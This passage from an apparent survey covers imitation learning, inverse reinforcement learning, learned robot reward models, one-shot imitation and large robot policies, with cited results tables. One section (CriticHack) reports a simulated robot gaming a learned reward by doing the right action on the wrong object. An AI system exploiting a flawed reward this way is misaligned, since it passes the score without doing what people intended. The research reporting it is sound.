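If the demonstrator makes 7 deliveries and causes 1 unit of damage, while the learner makes 10 and causes 8, the gap is −3 for deliveries and −7 for damage. The learner loses points for deliveries, even though the demonstrator wants them, because it currently makes more than the demonstrator does. Once the totals match, the gap is zero and no reward is left to use in a new task.

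This method scored 16 percent higher on average than its competitors on ten simulated control tasks, after one demonstration that showed states but not actions. That is a good result for imitation in the same environment. The method also learns the features, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they generally can't guarantee these features can express the demonstrator's reward.

### Pooling data from people with different goals

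A person's demonstrations usually cover only the places that person has reason to visit. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fill these gaps with other people's data. They want to predict, for example, how commuters who weigh speed, cost and crowding differently will travel after a train line closes.

Simply pooling everyone's choices would average away these differences. They instead assume that the choices have a *low-rank* structure. For each agent, state and action, they take the logarithm of how much more likely the action is than a reference action. They then write the resulting table as

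$$\Theta = W\Phi$$

where $\Phi$ contains $k$ patterns of choice that all agents share, and each row of $W$ contains one agent's weights on those patterns.

Suppose the model uses one pattern, and Ann's score for taking the stairs instead of the lift is 1 while Ben's is 2. If only Ann visits the archive, where her score for turning left is 0.5, the model gives Ben a score of 1 for turning left there. If the model uses two patterns, one for speed and one for care, the archive's visitors must differ in both. If they all care only about speed, the model can't learn from their choices what a careful person would do there.

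The method uses this shared model to clone all the agents jointly, then converts each pattern into a reward component and combines the components using each agent's weights. The slow conversion therefore runs once per pattern instead of once per agent. To make the reward unique, Tran and colleagues also fix its average over actions in each state, much as Hao and colleagues did with an anchor policy.

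For large enough samples, their bound on the loss in the target environment has the form

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;\frac{b_{\pi^*}+b_{\hat\pi}}{c_0(1-\gamma_2)}\sqrt{\frac{k\nu}{n}\log\frac{2(N+m)}{\delta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $m$ the number of state-action pairs, $n$ the number of observed choices and $\gamma_2$ the target discount factor. The quantity $\nu$ depends on how the data are spread over agents and states, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The terms $b_{\pi^*}$ and $b_{\hat\pi}$ measure how much the target environment magnifies errors for the best policy and the learned one. The most important quantity is $c_0$, which measures how visible any error consistent with the low-rank structure would be in the data. If some such error would be invisible, $c_0$ is zero and there is no guarantee, however many choices the learner observes. Otherwise,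 four times as much data halves the bound.

The theorem assumes exact low rank, known dynamics and demonstrators who follow the standard noise model. It also covers a slower version of the method than the one used in the experiments. The experimental version skips a normalization step to save time, but the two versions recovered rewards about equally well.

An experiment by Tran and colleagues supports the point about coverage. They deleted data from the agents who revealed most about one pattern in certain states. As a control, they deleted the same number of observations elsewhere. The targeted deletions caused a larger error than the control deletions, mainly in that pattern. The variety of agents who visit a state therefore matters as well as the number of visits.

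They also measured how well inferred rewards correlated with the true rewards in states the agent itself had not visited. These results are for 128 agents with 500 choices each.

| Simulation | Low-rank pooling | Each agent separately | Four clusters of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Collecting objects in four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommending items | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

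The transfer test used only the recommender, where simulated users grow tired of a topic after 5 to 8 clicks. In the target environment, each user's favorite topic appeared less often. Cloning did well when the topic's frequency stayed the same and got worse as the topic became rarer, while planning with the low-rank rewards gave the best results across the changes in frequency.

Inferring a reward was not enough by itself. For every extra 10 percent of time spent in states a user had not visited before, two other IRL methods lost 17.1 and 17.6 percentage points of the best possible return, while the low-rank method showed no clear loss. This is some of the best evidence for combining reward inference with varied data, but it comes from one simulation, in which the planner knew the new dynamics exactly. Tran and colleagues left the other two simulations out of the test partly because plausible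 changes there did not take agents into states that were unfamiliar enough.

### Rewards that don't add up

Rewards inferred separately may have different scales. Suppose the robot learns from Ann that deliveries are worth 1, and from Ben that damage is bad. If Ben acts optimally, weights of −1 and −0.2 on damage fit his behavior equally well, because multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. But when the robot adds Ben's reward to Ann's, a weight of −1 favors the careful policy and a weight of −0.2 favors the fast one.

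Assuming that demonstrators are noisy gives the learned rewards a scale, but that scale may be wrong, because someone who rarely slips appears to care more than someone who often makes mistakes. Filos and colleagues therefore interpret the size of an agent's weights as partly a measure of how greedily it pursues its goal. Mendez and colleagues standardize rewards before comparing them, and the correlations in Tran and colleagues' results also ignore scale, so neither measure shows whether the rewards can safely be added. A demonstration in which one person has to trade deliveries against damage would be more informative.

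Some preferences can't be expressed as weighted sums of features. Suppose a third policy makes 8 deliveries with 5 units of damage. Whatever fixed weight the owner gives to damage, policy 1 or policy 2 scores higher. But the third policy is the best of the three for an owner who wants as many deliveries as possible with no more than 5 units of damage a day. The robot could add a feature for exceeding the limit, but someone would have to think of it before the robot learned its totals.

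Small departures from a weighted sum of the features matter less. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to tasks whose rewards the features can't express exactly. If the closest weighted sum is off by at most 0.1 per step, the resulting estimate of a policy's total discounted reward is off by at most 1 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

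### One model for many tasks

A *behavior foundation model* learns a large family of policies in advance and selects one when a user supplies a task. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta Motivo, a model of this kind for a simulated humanoid with 23 powered body parts. Its successor features predict visits to states instead of totals for a few hand-picked features, so a user can specify a wide range of rewards.

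The model has two main networks. For a policy with code $z$, the product $F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')$ estimates how often the humanoid will later visit state $s'$, relative to how common that state is in the training data. The code also represents the task, and the policy chooses the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$. A user can obtain a code from sampled rewards or from the $n$ states of a demonstration:

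$$z_{\text{reward}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r(s_i)\,B(s_i),\qquad z_{\text{demo}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i B(s_i)$$

Neither calculation requires further training. The second formula, from Pirotta and colleagues (2024), is the first with a reward of 1 for every demonstrated state. It therefore turns the demonstration into a very literal reward. Like the state-matching learner at the locked door, it gives the goal no extra weight, and shuffling the demonstrated states would give the same code.

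If its code has unlimited dimensions and its data cover every state, this kind of model can produce the best policy for any reward. With limited dimensions and poor data, it tends to collapse to a few policies that perform badly. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore add imitation to the training. A discriminator compares the humanoid's states with recordings of human movement, and the policies earn a bonus for resembling the recordings. The resulting model made the humanoid move in a human-like way and was competitive with methods trained for individual tasks.

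This result shows that copying can be useful even when the user specifies a reward, because it keeps the learner's policies close to movements that work. But all the training used one body shape. The network $F$ stores the effects of that body's actions, so a much heavier humanoid would probably need more training before it could follow either kind of instruction.

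## Robot rewards learned from human demonstrations

A video of a person opening a drawer shows where the hand and the drawer are in each frame. It doesn't record how hard the person pulled, and a robot doesn't have the muscles that produced the movement, so the video alone contains no actions for behavioral cloning to copy. Researchers still want to use such videos because, as the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) points out, they are far more abundant than robot demonstrations.

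An inverse dynamics model can infer the actions missing from a video, but only if the robot can follow the person's path. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A person would probably scoop them all up together, but a two-fingered gripper might have to move them one by one, passing through states that never occur in the video, such as one pen in the cup and four on the table. A score for progress on the task can still apply to both the person and the robot.

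### Learning progress from different bodies

XIRL learns this score from videos of several bodies doing the same task. A neural network $\phi$ turns each frame into a list of 32 numbers, called an embedding. The program then aligns the videos in time without any human labels. It takes frame $t$ of one video, finds the closest match in a second video, and then finds that frame's closest match in the first video. If this last match is frame $\mu$, the network receives a penalty of $(\mu-t)^2$.

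Suppose frame 55 of a slow gripper's video matches frame 24 of a fast gripper's video, but matching frame 24 back to the slow video gives frame 70. The penalty is $(70 - 55)^2 = 225$. An embedding that recorded only the shape of the body would do badly, because matching back would give about the same frame whatever the starting frame. To return to the right frame, the network has to represent something that changes during the task in both videos, such as how far the objects have moved.

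The program then averages the embeddings of the final frames to get a goal, $g$, and rewards the robot for getting close to it:

$$r(s)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert\phi(s)-g\rVert^2$$

where $\kappa$ is a scale factor. The robot practises with this reward and can find its own way to the goal.

Zakka and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-dimensional sweeping task adapted from the MAGICAL benchmark. Four bodies, three sticks of different lengths and a gripper, each had to push three objects into a zone. The gripper took more than twice as much time as the longest stick. In each test, the program learned a reward from three of the bodies and used it to train the fourth. The fourth learned faster with this reward than with other learned rewards, and in some cases faster than with the true reward, which came only at the end of a run.

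The researchers also learned a reward from real videos of people pushing objects and used it to train a simulated arm. They did not train a physical robot, and each task needed its own set of videos.

### A reward from one human video

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, wanted one reward model that could handle new tasks. They trained a network, the domain-agnostic video discriminator, to judge whether two videos show the same task. The training pairs mixed robot demonstrations with crowd-sourced videos of people. A user specifies a new task by supplying one video of a person doing it. The robot predicts a video for each of many possible action sequences and carries out the sequence whose video best matches the person's.

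In simulation, training on human videos as well as robot videos raised the success rate in altered scenes by about 20 percentage points. On three new tasks, the best version succeeded 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a version trained only on robot videos. On a physical arm in an unfamiliar toy kitchen, the best version succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on a familiar task and 14 of 20 on a new one, while the robot-only versions succeeded in 5 to 8 of 20.

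Both 2021 methods are now mainly of historical interest. Later models build on larger pretrained networks and let the user describe the task in words.

### General-purpose reward models

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks, plus about 356,000 robot recordings from a public collection. Given a video of a robot and an instruction, the model estimates progress from 0 to 1. In training, a frame halfway through a successful video is labeled 0.5, and every frame of a video that doesn't match the instruction is labeled 0.

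Videos of successful attempts don't show what failure looks like, so the program simulates failures by playing part of a video backwards. A robot picking up a cup then appears to drop it, and the correct score falls. Without these rewound videos, the model was much worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new tasks, and its rank correlation with the correct order fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

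In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created examples of failure by changing the instruction. For example, they relabeled a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot as a failed attempt to clean the pot. They trained models on 45,072 examples to score each finished attempt from 1 to 5. On 2,831 test examples with new task descriptions, the larger model's average error was 0.665 points, slightly better than GPT-5 mini's 0.691. The larger model's error ranged from 0.10 on one group of recordings to 1.39 on another, which came from a two-armed robot. The test did not hold out whole robots, so it provides little evidence of how well the model would work on new ones.

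*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model on new robot bodies. Its training data contain more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. The model learns to estimate progress from successful runs and also learns which of two runs is better, so it can use failures that nobody has scored. The test set covered six bodies, three absent from the training data. Robometer's ranking of attempts correlated with the true order at 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model.

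All three groups then used their rewards to train physical robots.

| Reward model and task | Success before practice | Success after practice | Comparison after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND, average of five tasks | 12% | 68% | 10% with an older reward model |
| RoboReward, moving a toy monkey | 5% | 50% | 75% with human rewards |
| RoboReward, opening a drawer | 10% | 80% | 90% with human rewards |
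| Robometer, one-stage task | 20% | 85% | 55% with RoboReward |
| Robometer, two-stage task | 20% | 70% | 20% with RoboReward |

These are large gains for little practice. ReWiND's robot trained for an hour, and Robometer's took at most 45 minutes on the one-stage task.

### Comparisons with direct imitation

The table does not show that inferring a reward beats copying, because the imitation policies that RoboReward and Robometer started from did not get the extra practice. Lee and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so their robot made at least 85 further attempts at each task. A person could have used that time to give the cloned policy new demonstrations.

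Lee and colleagues have a good control for the quality of the reward. With the same amount of practice on the toy monkey, the robot reached only 10 percent success using scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics, so practice alone was not enough.

Chen and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison. They cloned a policy from the same robot demonstrations that their reward model used, and gave it a video of the task as input. It succeeded 15 percent of the time on the new simulated tasks, which was worse than acting at random, because it had learned to ignore the video and repeat one familiar movement. But the reward-based robot had also learned from human videos, and had learned to predict outcomes from recordings of its own random movements. The cloned policy used neither source of data, and it was not tested on the physical arm.

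None of these experiments compares inferring rewards with copying policies using the same data and the same amount of time on a physical robot. Such comparisons seem to be rare, although they would answer the question more directly than another test of two reward models.

Robots often combine learned rewards with copied policies. RoboReward and Robometer both trained their robots with a method that leaves the cloned policy intact and learns which random noise to feed into it. The noise determines which movement the policy produces, so the reward mostly selects among movements that the robot learned by copying. Zhang, Luo and colleagues likewise found that a robot's initial success strongly predicted how well it would learn a new task, and that their reward did not help a policy that confidently did the wrong thing.

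Reward models can also be used to select demonstrations for a policy to copy. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer to pick useful clips from unlabeled recordings, then trained a large robot policy to imitate them. On average, its success rate was 4.5 times that of a policy trained on clips chosen by the best alternative method.

### Partial success and hidden views

Reward models make mistakes that a person would easily notice. Lee and colleagues give three examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. It gave a perfect 5 to a robot that missed a drawer handle and left the drawer shut, but only a 2 to one that opened the drawer. It also gave a 5 when a toy monkey was still hanging above a towel. Its description of the first video wrongly included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling.

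ReWiND gave poor scores to a successful demonstration of two arms scrubbing a plate, probably because the camera angle was bad, the sponge was partly hidden, and the public recordings contained no two-armed robots.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested for such mistakes systematically in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They labeled 1,117 videos of real robots and compared 27 evaluators, including general-purpose AI models. The table shows how well some of the evaluators ranked finished attempts (1 is perfect) and how well they detected when a robot lost progress, for example by dropping an object.

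| Model | Ranking of finished attempts | Share of losses noticed | Share of reported losses that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, smaller model | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown whole videos | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

The best models are useful for picking good attempts from a collection. None is reliable at detecting lost progress, which matters more when a robot trains on the score at every step. Placing an object in the wrong location was especially hard to detect, because it looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. When the camera did not show the result, no model had a way to mark the outcome as unknown.

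These problems don't show up in a popular test, in which researchers often check whether a model's score rises over the course of a successful video. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a score based only on elapsed time gets a perfect result on this test. Giving ReWiND's model the position of every frame had a similar effect. The correlation between its scores and progress through successful videos rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but the model became worse at ranking attempts.

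Training on a learned reward can make a small error in it more serious, as in the earlier tests that optimized a frozen reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot with Robometer's scores. The robot completed the task more often, but it also more often performed the right action on the wrong object, such as opening another drawer. Training on the simulator's own signal for task completion increased only the successes. Checking only Robometer's accuracy and the robot's success rate would not have revealed the problem.

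In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) try to prevent rewards from relying on misleading cues. Their program uses a language model to infer what a demonstrator wanted, then matches unfamiliar situations to familiar ones that call for the same behavior. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, this worked better than matching by appearance or by the meaning of words. They also demonstrated it on a physical robot arm.

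### The cost of practice

A robot that learns from a reward has to practise first, unlike one that uses a cloned policy, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. ReWiND also needed a person to mark successes. Robometer detected successes automatically, but people still had to reset the scene.

A mistaken score can waste a robot's practice. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report that RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the error.

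A reward model that scores only progress can also encourage damage. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, describe a robot that knocks over a bowl while moving an object towards its destination. Such a model would reward this because the object is getting closer. The spill may do little harm if the bowl is a plastic one in a laboratory, but a bowl in a kitchen could hold hot soup. The main results for ReWiND, RoboReward and Robometer are success rates, which don't show how often the robots hit or broke something while learning.

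### What twenty trials can establish

Robometer's 85 percent success rate comes from 17 successes in 20 trials, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 62 to 97 percent. The starting policy succeeded 4 times in 20, with an interval of 6 to 44 percent, so luck is a poor explanation for the improvement. The evidence that Robometer is better than RoboReward on this task is weaker. RoboReward led to 11 successes, and if the two trained policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 8 percent of the time.

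Twenty trials are therefore enough to show that a reward learned from other recordings taught this robot to do this task in this room, but too few to rank methods with similar results. More trials of the same policy would only partly help, because another training run with the same reward might produce a better or worse policy. To learn how well a method transfers in general, researchers would have to repeat the training and vary the robots, rooms and tasks.

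Small tests provide even less evidence about rare accidents. If a robot breaks nothing in 20 trials, its true accident rate could still be as high as 14 percent. It would take about 300 trials without an accident to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent.

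## Robots that learn a new task from one demonstration

A robot that trains on a learned reward has to practise each new task, and one trained by ordinary behavioural cloning needs many new demonstrations. Meta-imitation avoids both by doing most of the learning in advance. An engineer trains the robot on many tasks until it can perform a new one after a single demonstration. Reward inference can benefit from the same preparation. If the robot has learned from earlier tasks what people usually want, one demonstration of a new task leaves fewer plausible rewards.

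### New tasks and new arrangements

Suppose a robot has learned to put any of four objects into any of four bins. If someone moves the bins, the robot faces the same task in a new arrangement. *Towards More Generalizable One-shot Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) treats all 16 pairs of object and bin as variations of one task, so a pair the robot never practised would not count as a new task, whereas opening a drawer would. According to the same paper, earlier studies of one-shot imitation had evaluated each robot within a single task.

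Some recent work still tests only new arrangements. In *SAIL* (2026), a vision-language model receives successful runs of a task such as handing over a banana and must plan the same task from different starting conditions.

### Giving the demonstration to the policy

The simplest method gives the policy the demonstration as an extra input. Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, trained a policy $\pi_\theta(a|o,d)$ that chooses an action from the current observation $o$ and a demonstration $d$. Each training example uses two demonstrations of the same task, with the objects starting in different places. The policy receives all of the first and has to predict the actions in the second:

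$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{d,d'}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a'_t\,|\,o'_t,d)\Big]$$

Here $o'_t$ and $a'_t$ come from the second demonstration, $d'$. This is behavioral cloning, but repeating the first demonstration's movements would give the wrong actions for the second, so the network has to extract something both demonstrations share, such as which block goes on which.

Duan and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that stacked blocks into towers. They trained it on 140 layouts, with 1,000 demonstrations of each, and tested it on 43 others. When the arm was trained with DAgger's corrections, its success rate on the new layouts was 95 percent for stacking two blocks, 51 percent for six and 18 percent for eight. Plain cloning gave similar results.

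Most failures came from clumsy handling. In seven-block tasks, the arm built a wrong layout in less than 1 percent of runs, but in about half it made an error it could not recover from, such as knocking a block off the table. Some of those runs might have ended in a wrong layout if they had continued. The policy was therefore good at identifying the layout, although every test used the same basic skill of stacking one block on another.

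### Updating the policy with one gradient step

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, used the demonstration to change the policy's weights. If $L(\theta;d)$ is the policy's error in predicting the actions in demonstration $d$, the robot adapts by taking a step that reduces this error:

$$\theta' = \theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta;d)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. One step normally achieves little. The program therefore searches for starting weights from which one step works well, as measured on a second demonstration of the same task:

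$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{tasks}} L\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(\theta;d);\,d'\big)$$

Suppose a policy has one weight, the distance it pushes a cup, and one learning step halves the gap between that distance and the demonstrated one. If the training tasks require pushes of 20 and 40 centimetres, the best starting weight is 30, because one step then gives 25 or 35. Starting at 0 would give 10 or 20. In a large network, the search for starting weights can also find ones for which a small step changes which object the robot moves towards.

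Finn and colleagues tested learning from one demonstration on a physical robot that had to put an object it was holding into one of three containers. The robot trained on about 1,300 demonstrations, then received one demonstration with unfamiliar objects. It placed the object in the correct container in 90 percent of trials. Two other policies, one that took the demonstration as input and one that took only its final image, succeeded in 25 percent, no better than choosing a container at random.

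This result favors gradient steps when data are scarce. Duan and colleagues had used about a hundred times as many demonstrations. More recent systems have made the first method work on physical robots. Finn and colleagues also trained a version that adapted from a video without recorded actions and succeeded 68 percent of the time.

### Inferring a reward from a few demonstrations

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same kind of step to a reward network. The error is now how improbable the demonstrations are under the reward. If the demonstrator spends 40 percent of the time in the kitchen, but a planner using the current reward would spend 10 percent there, the gradient step raises the kitchen's reward.

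Many rewards would make the kitchen attractive. The program starts from a reward it chose to suit the training tasks and adjusts it in only a few steps, so the reward it finds is close to the starting one. The starting weights therefore act as a prior, meaning expectations about what people want before the program sees the new demonstration.

In one simulation, each task used three of 100 pictured objects, one as the goal and two as obstacles. The learner watched demonstrations on one map and then had to plan on another with the objects rearranged. With the learned prior, it did well after fewer than ten demonstrations. When it learned a reward from scratch, it needed about 20 demonstrations to do as well.

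The second simulation used first-person views of houses, with tasks such as carrying a cup to a bedroom. After five demonstrations of a new task in a house not seen in training, planning succeeded 82.6 percent of the time with the adapted reward and 76.5 percent with a reward learned from scratch, while a cloned policy succeeded 9.4 percent of the time. The prior therefore accounted for only about 6 of the 73 percentage points separating the adapted reward from cloning. The planner also used the house's dynamics to compute the best policy for each reward, so the comparison with cloning reflects this extra information as well as reward inference, as in the locked-door example.

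### Policies and rewards from the same demonstration

A fairer comparison would give the same new demonstration to a policy and a reward that were trained together. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) did this in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, using a method called PEMIRL. One network turns a demonstration $\tau$ into a code $m$ that represents the task. A policy $\pi(a|s,m)$ and a reward $f(s,a,m)$ both take this code as input and train against each other, as in AIRL.

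The networks could ignore the code and learn an average of all the tasks. To prevent this, the training objective includes $\mathbb{E}[\log q(m|\tau)]$, where $q$ is the network that infers the code $m$. This term is high when $q$ can recover $m$ from $\tau$, the behavior the reward produces, so different codes must lead to different behavior.

Yu and colleagues reused the moved wall and the disabled ant. They gave the learner one demonstration of a new goal in the maze, or of a walking direction for the ant, then either kept the dynamics the same or changed them. The first three rows below show policies used directly, and the next two show new policies trained in the changed environment on a frozen reward. Higher scores are better.

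| What the learner used | Maze, same wall | Maze, moved wall | Healthy ant | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy with a task code | −6.7 | −28.6 | 219 | −28 |
| Adversarial policy with a task code | −7.7 | −29.4 | 872 | −51 |
| PEMIRL's policy | −7.4 | −28.9 | 846 | −47 |
| Adversarial method's discriminator as a reward | – | −29.7 | – | −39 |
| PEMIRL's reward | – | −9.0 | – | 153 |
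| Demonstrator | −5.2 | −5.4 | 969 | 331 |

Copying worked well enough when the dynamics stayed the same. The cloned policy did slightly better than PEMIRL's in the maze, and the adversarial policy did slightly better than PEMIRL's with the ant. When the dynamics changed, all three policies failed, but a new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward still reached the goal. The reward and PEMIRL's failed policy used the same code, so the code was evidently enough to identify the goal.

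As in the original AIRL tests, practice in the changed environment doesn't explain this success by itself, because the policy trained on the discriminator also practised there and failed. But the wall had been on the same side throughout the original training, so none of the policies needed to learn another route. The ant also had only two tasks, walking forwards or backwards, so a demonstration only had to show which direction to walk.

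### Recent in-context imitation

Researchers now usually keep the policy's weights fixed and supply demonstrations as input, an approach called in-context imitation. In *Instant Policy*, Vosylius and Johns (2024) trained such a policy almost entirely on invented tasks. Their simulator scatters everyday objects, picks random points on or near them, and moves a gripper through those points in order. Repeating the sequence with the objects in other positions gives several demonstrations of the same meaningless task. The policy has to learn how to use a demonstration, because these particular tasks won't come up again after training.

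After training on the equivalent of 700,000 such runs, the policy reached 71 percent success on 24 simulated household tasks, given two demonstrations of each. Three other designs trained on the same data reached 34 to 38 percent. On a physical robot, after a little extra training on real demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 89 percent of trials across 16 tasks, such as putting a kettle on a stove.

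Those tests moved the objects but used the same ones as the demonstrations. When Vosylius and Johns substituted objects of a different shape, the success rate was 40 percent after one demonstration and 90 percent after four, each with a different object. One demonstration may not show which part of an object matters. After one or two demonstrations, the robot never managed to unplug an unfamiliar charger.

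Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, taught a robot 1,000 tasks with one demonstration each. Recording the demonstrations took 17 hours. Their method, MT3, stores the demonstrations rather than training a policy to choose the movements. Given a description of the task and an image of the scene, it retrieves the closest demonstration and estimates how the object's position differs from the recorded one. It then moves the gripper to the corresponding place and replays the recorded motion without checking the result.

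MT3 succeeded in 78 percent of attempts at the 1,000 tasks, with the objects in new positions, and in 68 percent of attempts at 100 tasks with new objects. In a smaller experiment, it did better with three demonstrations per task than cloned policies did with 50. Dreczkowski and colleagues nevertheless expect a single cloned policy to outperform it given enough data, because MT3 cannot combine different demonstrations. If the right movement lies between two stored ones, MT3 has to use one of them.

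Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) studied what makes one demonstration enough in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* They trained a policy on 2,000 computer-generated drawings, showed it how a person made a new drawing, and then turned the board. Its error was 80.7 percent lower than that of a policy given only an image of the finished drawing. The variety of training tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations of each task.

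With too little variety in training, the policy confused the tasks. Patel and colleagues trained a real robot on just three ways of folding laundry and tested each 25 times. In 12 of the 75 trials, the robot performed all or part of a different fold from the one demonstrated. A version that received written instructions never made this mistake.

Some large pretrained models can also learn from a single example. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a robot model that gained this ability with more training, though on simple, short tasks. IoT Tech News gives its average success rate as 59 percent on ten tasks. However, *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a study in which one demonstration brought no overall gain when a language model chose the robot's actions directly. Learning from a video of a person is even harder,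 and *HOST* (2026) calls learning a new skill from one video an open problem.

### Has the robot inferred a goal?

A policy that adapts to a new layout after one demonstration may have, in effect, inferred a goal. The case for this is fairly persuasive for Duan and colleagues' block-stacker. Its network received the positions in the demonstration but none of the actions, so it had to generate its own movements to build the same towers.

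MT3 shows why the conclusion doesn't follow in general. It adapts to new layouts by shifting a recorded movement to the object's new position, and nothing in the system represents why the person made that movement. A 2026 ICLR paper on in-context imitation with visual reasoning points out that the same actions can be consistent with different objectives. If someone puts a cup on a tray beside the kettle, the robot can't tell from that demonstration whether the cup belongs on the tray or beside the kettle. Its guess would show only if someone then separated the tray from the kettle.

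A policy might also use the demonstration only to recognize a similar training task, without learning the new one. Researchers distinguish task recognition from task learning in language models too, and *Entangle* (2026), on robots that learn from human videos, cites work on this distinction. The laundry robot's mistakes suggest recognition, because it substituted folds it had practised. Recognition doesn't explain the drawings well, because people made them specifically for the test. As the policy drew, its attention moved through the demonstration, so it was probably following the steps.

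Suppose a person carries a cup around a vase to a tray. The table shows what each kind of learner would probably do when the scene changes.

| Change after the demonstration | Infers the goal and plans | Follows the demonstrated steps | Recognizes a training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tray moves | Reaches the tray | Reaches the tray | Reaches the tray |
| The vase disappears | Goes straight to the tray | Still makes the detour | Repeats its usual route |
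| A box blocks the demonstrated route | Finds another way | Hits the box | Depends on its training |
| The tray is replaced by a kind of destination absent from training, and the person demonstrates again | Reaches it | Reaches it | Goes to a familiar destination |

Moving the tray, the most common kind of test, doesn't distinguish the three. Removing the vase distinguishes them only if the person didn't care about the route. When the task is to draw something, the route is the goal, so a robot that went straight to the final point would have misunderstood.

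Another test is to show the robot only the outcome. Duan and colleagues trained a separate policy on just the final layout, which fully specifies the task. On new six-block tasks it succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the policy that saw the whole demonstration. Vosylius and Johns found a much larger drop when they reduced a demonstration to its final point, but their policy had trained on longer demonstrations, so the unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop. In both studies the intermediate steps improved performance, but they can help a robot that knows the goal and plans poorly as well as one that only follows the demonstration.

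Blocking a robot's route is the most direct test of whether it can reach the goal another way. Dreczkowski and colleagues did not run this test, but they expect that MT3 would collide with the obstacle. *Instant Policy* has no way to avoid collisions either. Yu and colleagues ran this kind of test by moving a wall, and their copied policies failed.

A policy with more varied training might pass. In *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the training tasks can differ in dynamics as well as rewards. An engineer could train a policy on mazes with walls in many places, show it one run to a new goal, and then add a wall where no training maze had one. If the policy still reached the goal, neither replaying the demonstration nor recognizing a familiar maze would easily explain the result.

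## Large robot policies trained on many kinds of robot

Robotics companies collect demonstrations from many robots, buildings and tasks, which vary far more than a set of mazes, and train one network to copy them all. Some of these policies now work in homes that were not in their training data, and some can make a robot do tasks that nobody demonstrated on that robot. These results seriously challenge the claim that policies transfer badly.

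### How one network controls several robots

Most of these policies are *vision-language-action models*. Engineers start with a model that has learned from web data to answer questions about pictures, then train it to control robots. It receives camera images and joint positions, $o_t$, and an instruction, $\ell$, such as "put the dishes in the sink". It outputs the next short stretch of actions, often about a second's worth. The training objective is behavioral cloning with an instruction added:

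$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\,|\,o_t,\ell)\big]$$

where $a_{t:t+H}$ are the actions the demonstrator took next.

Images and instructions have much the same format for every robot, but actions do not. A fixed arm needs fewer commands than a wheeled robot with two arms. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) described only the movement of the robot's hand, using three numbers for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. The same seven numbers could produce different movements on different robots, because the researchers did not align the robots' coordinates, and the numbers were positions for some robots and speeds for others. $\pi_{0.5}$ (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) instead made the list of commands long enough for the most complicated robot and filled the unused places with zeros.

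Demonstrators may also do the same task in different ways. If half of them pass a vase on the left and half on the right, a network that predicts the average movement will hit the vase. O'Neill and colleagues divided the range of each number in an action into 256 intervals, so the network could give both directions a high probability. Many newer models use *flow matching*, which starts with random numbers and shifts them in a few steps towards an action that a demonstrator might have taken. Each run then passes the vase on one side or the other.

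### The first large pooled dataset

Until a few years ago, researchers usually trained a separate model for each robot. O'Neill and colleagues combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot. For their experiments, they used the data they had at the time, which came from nine robot arms. They retrained two existing Google models, RT-1 and the much larger RT-2, on this data and named the results RT-1-X and RT-2-X. They then ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

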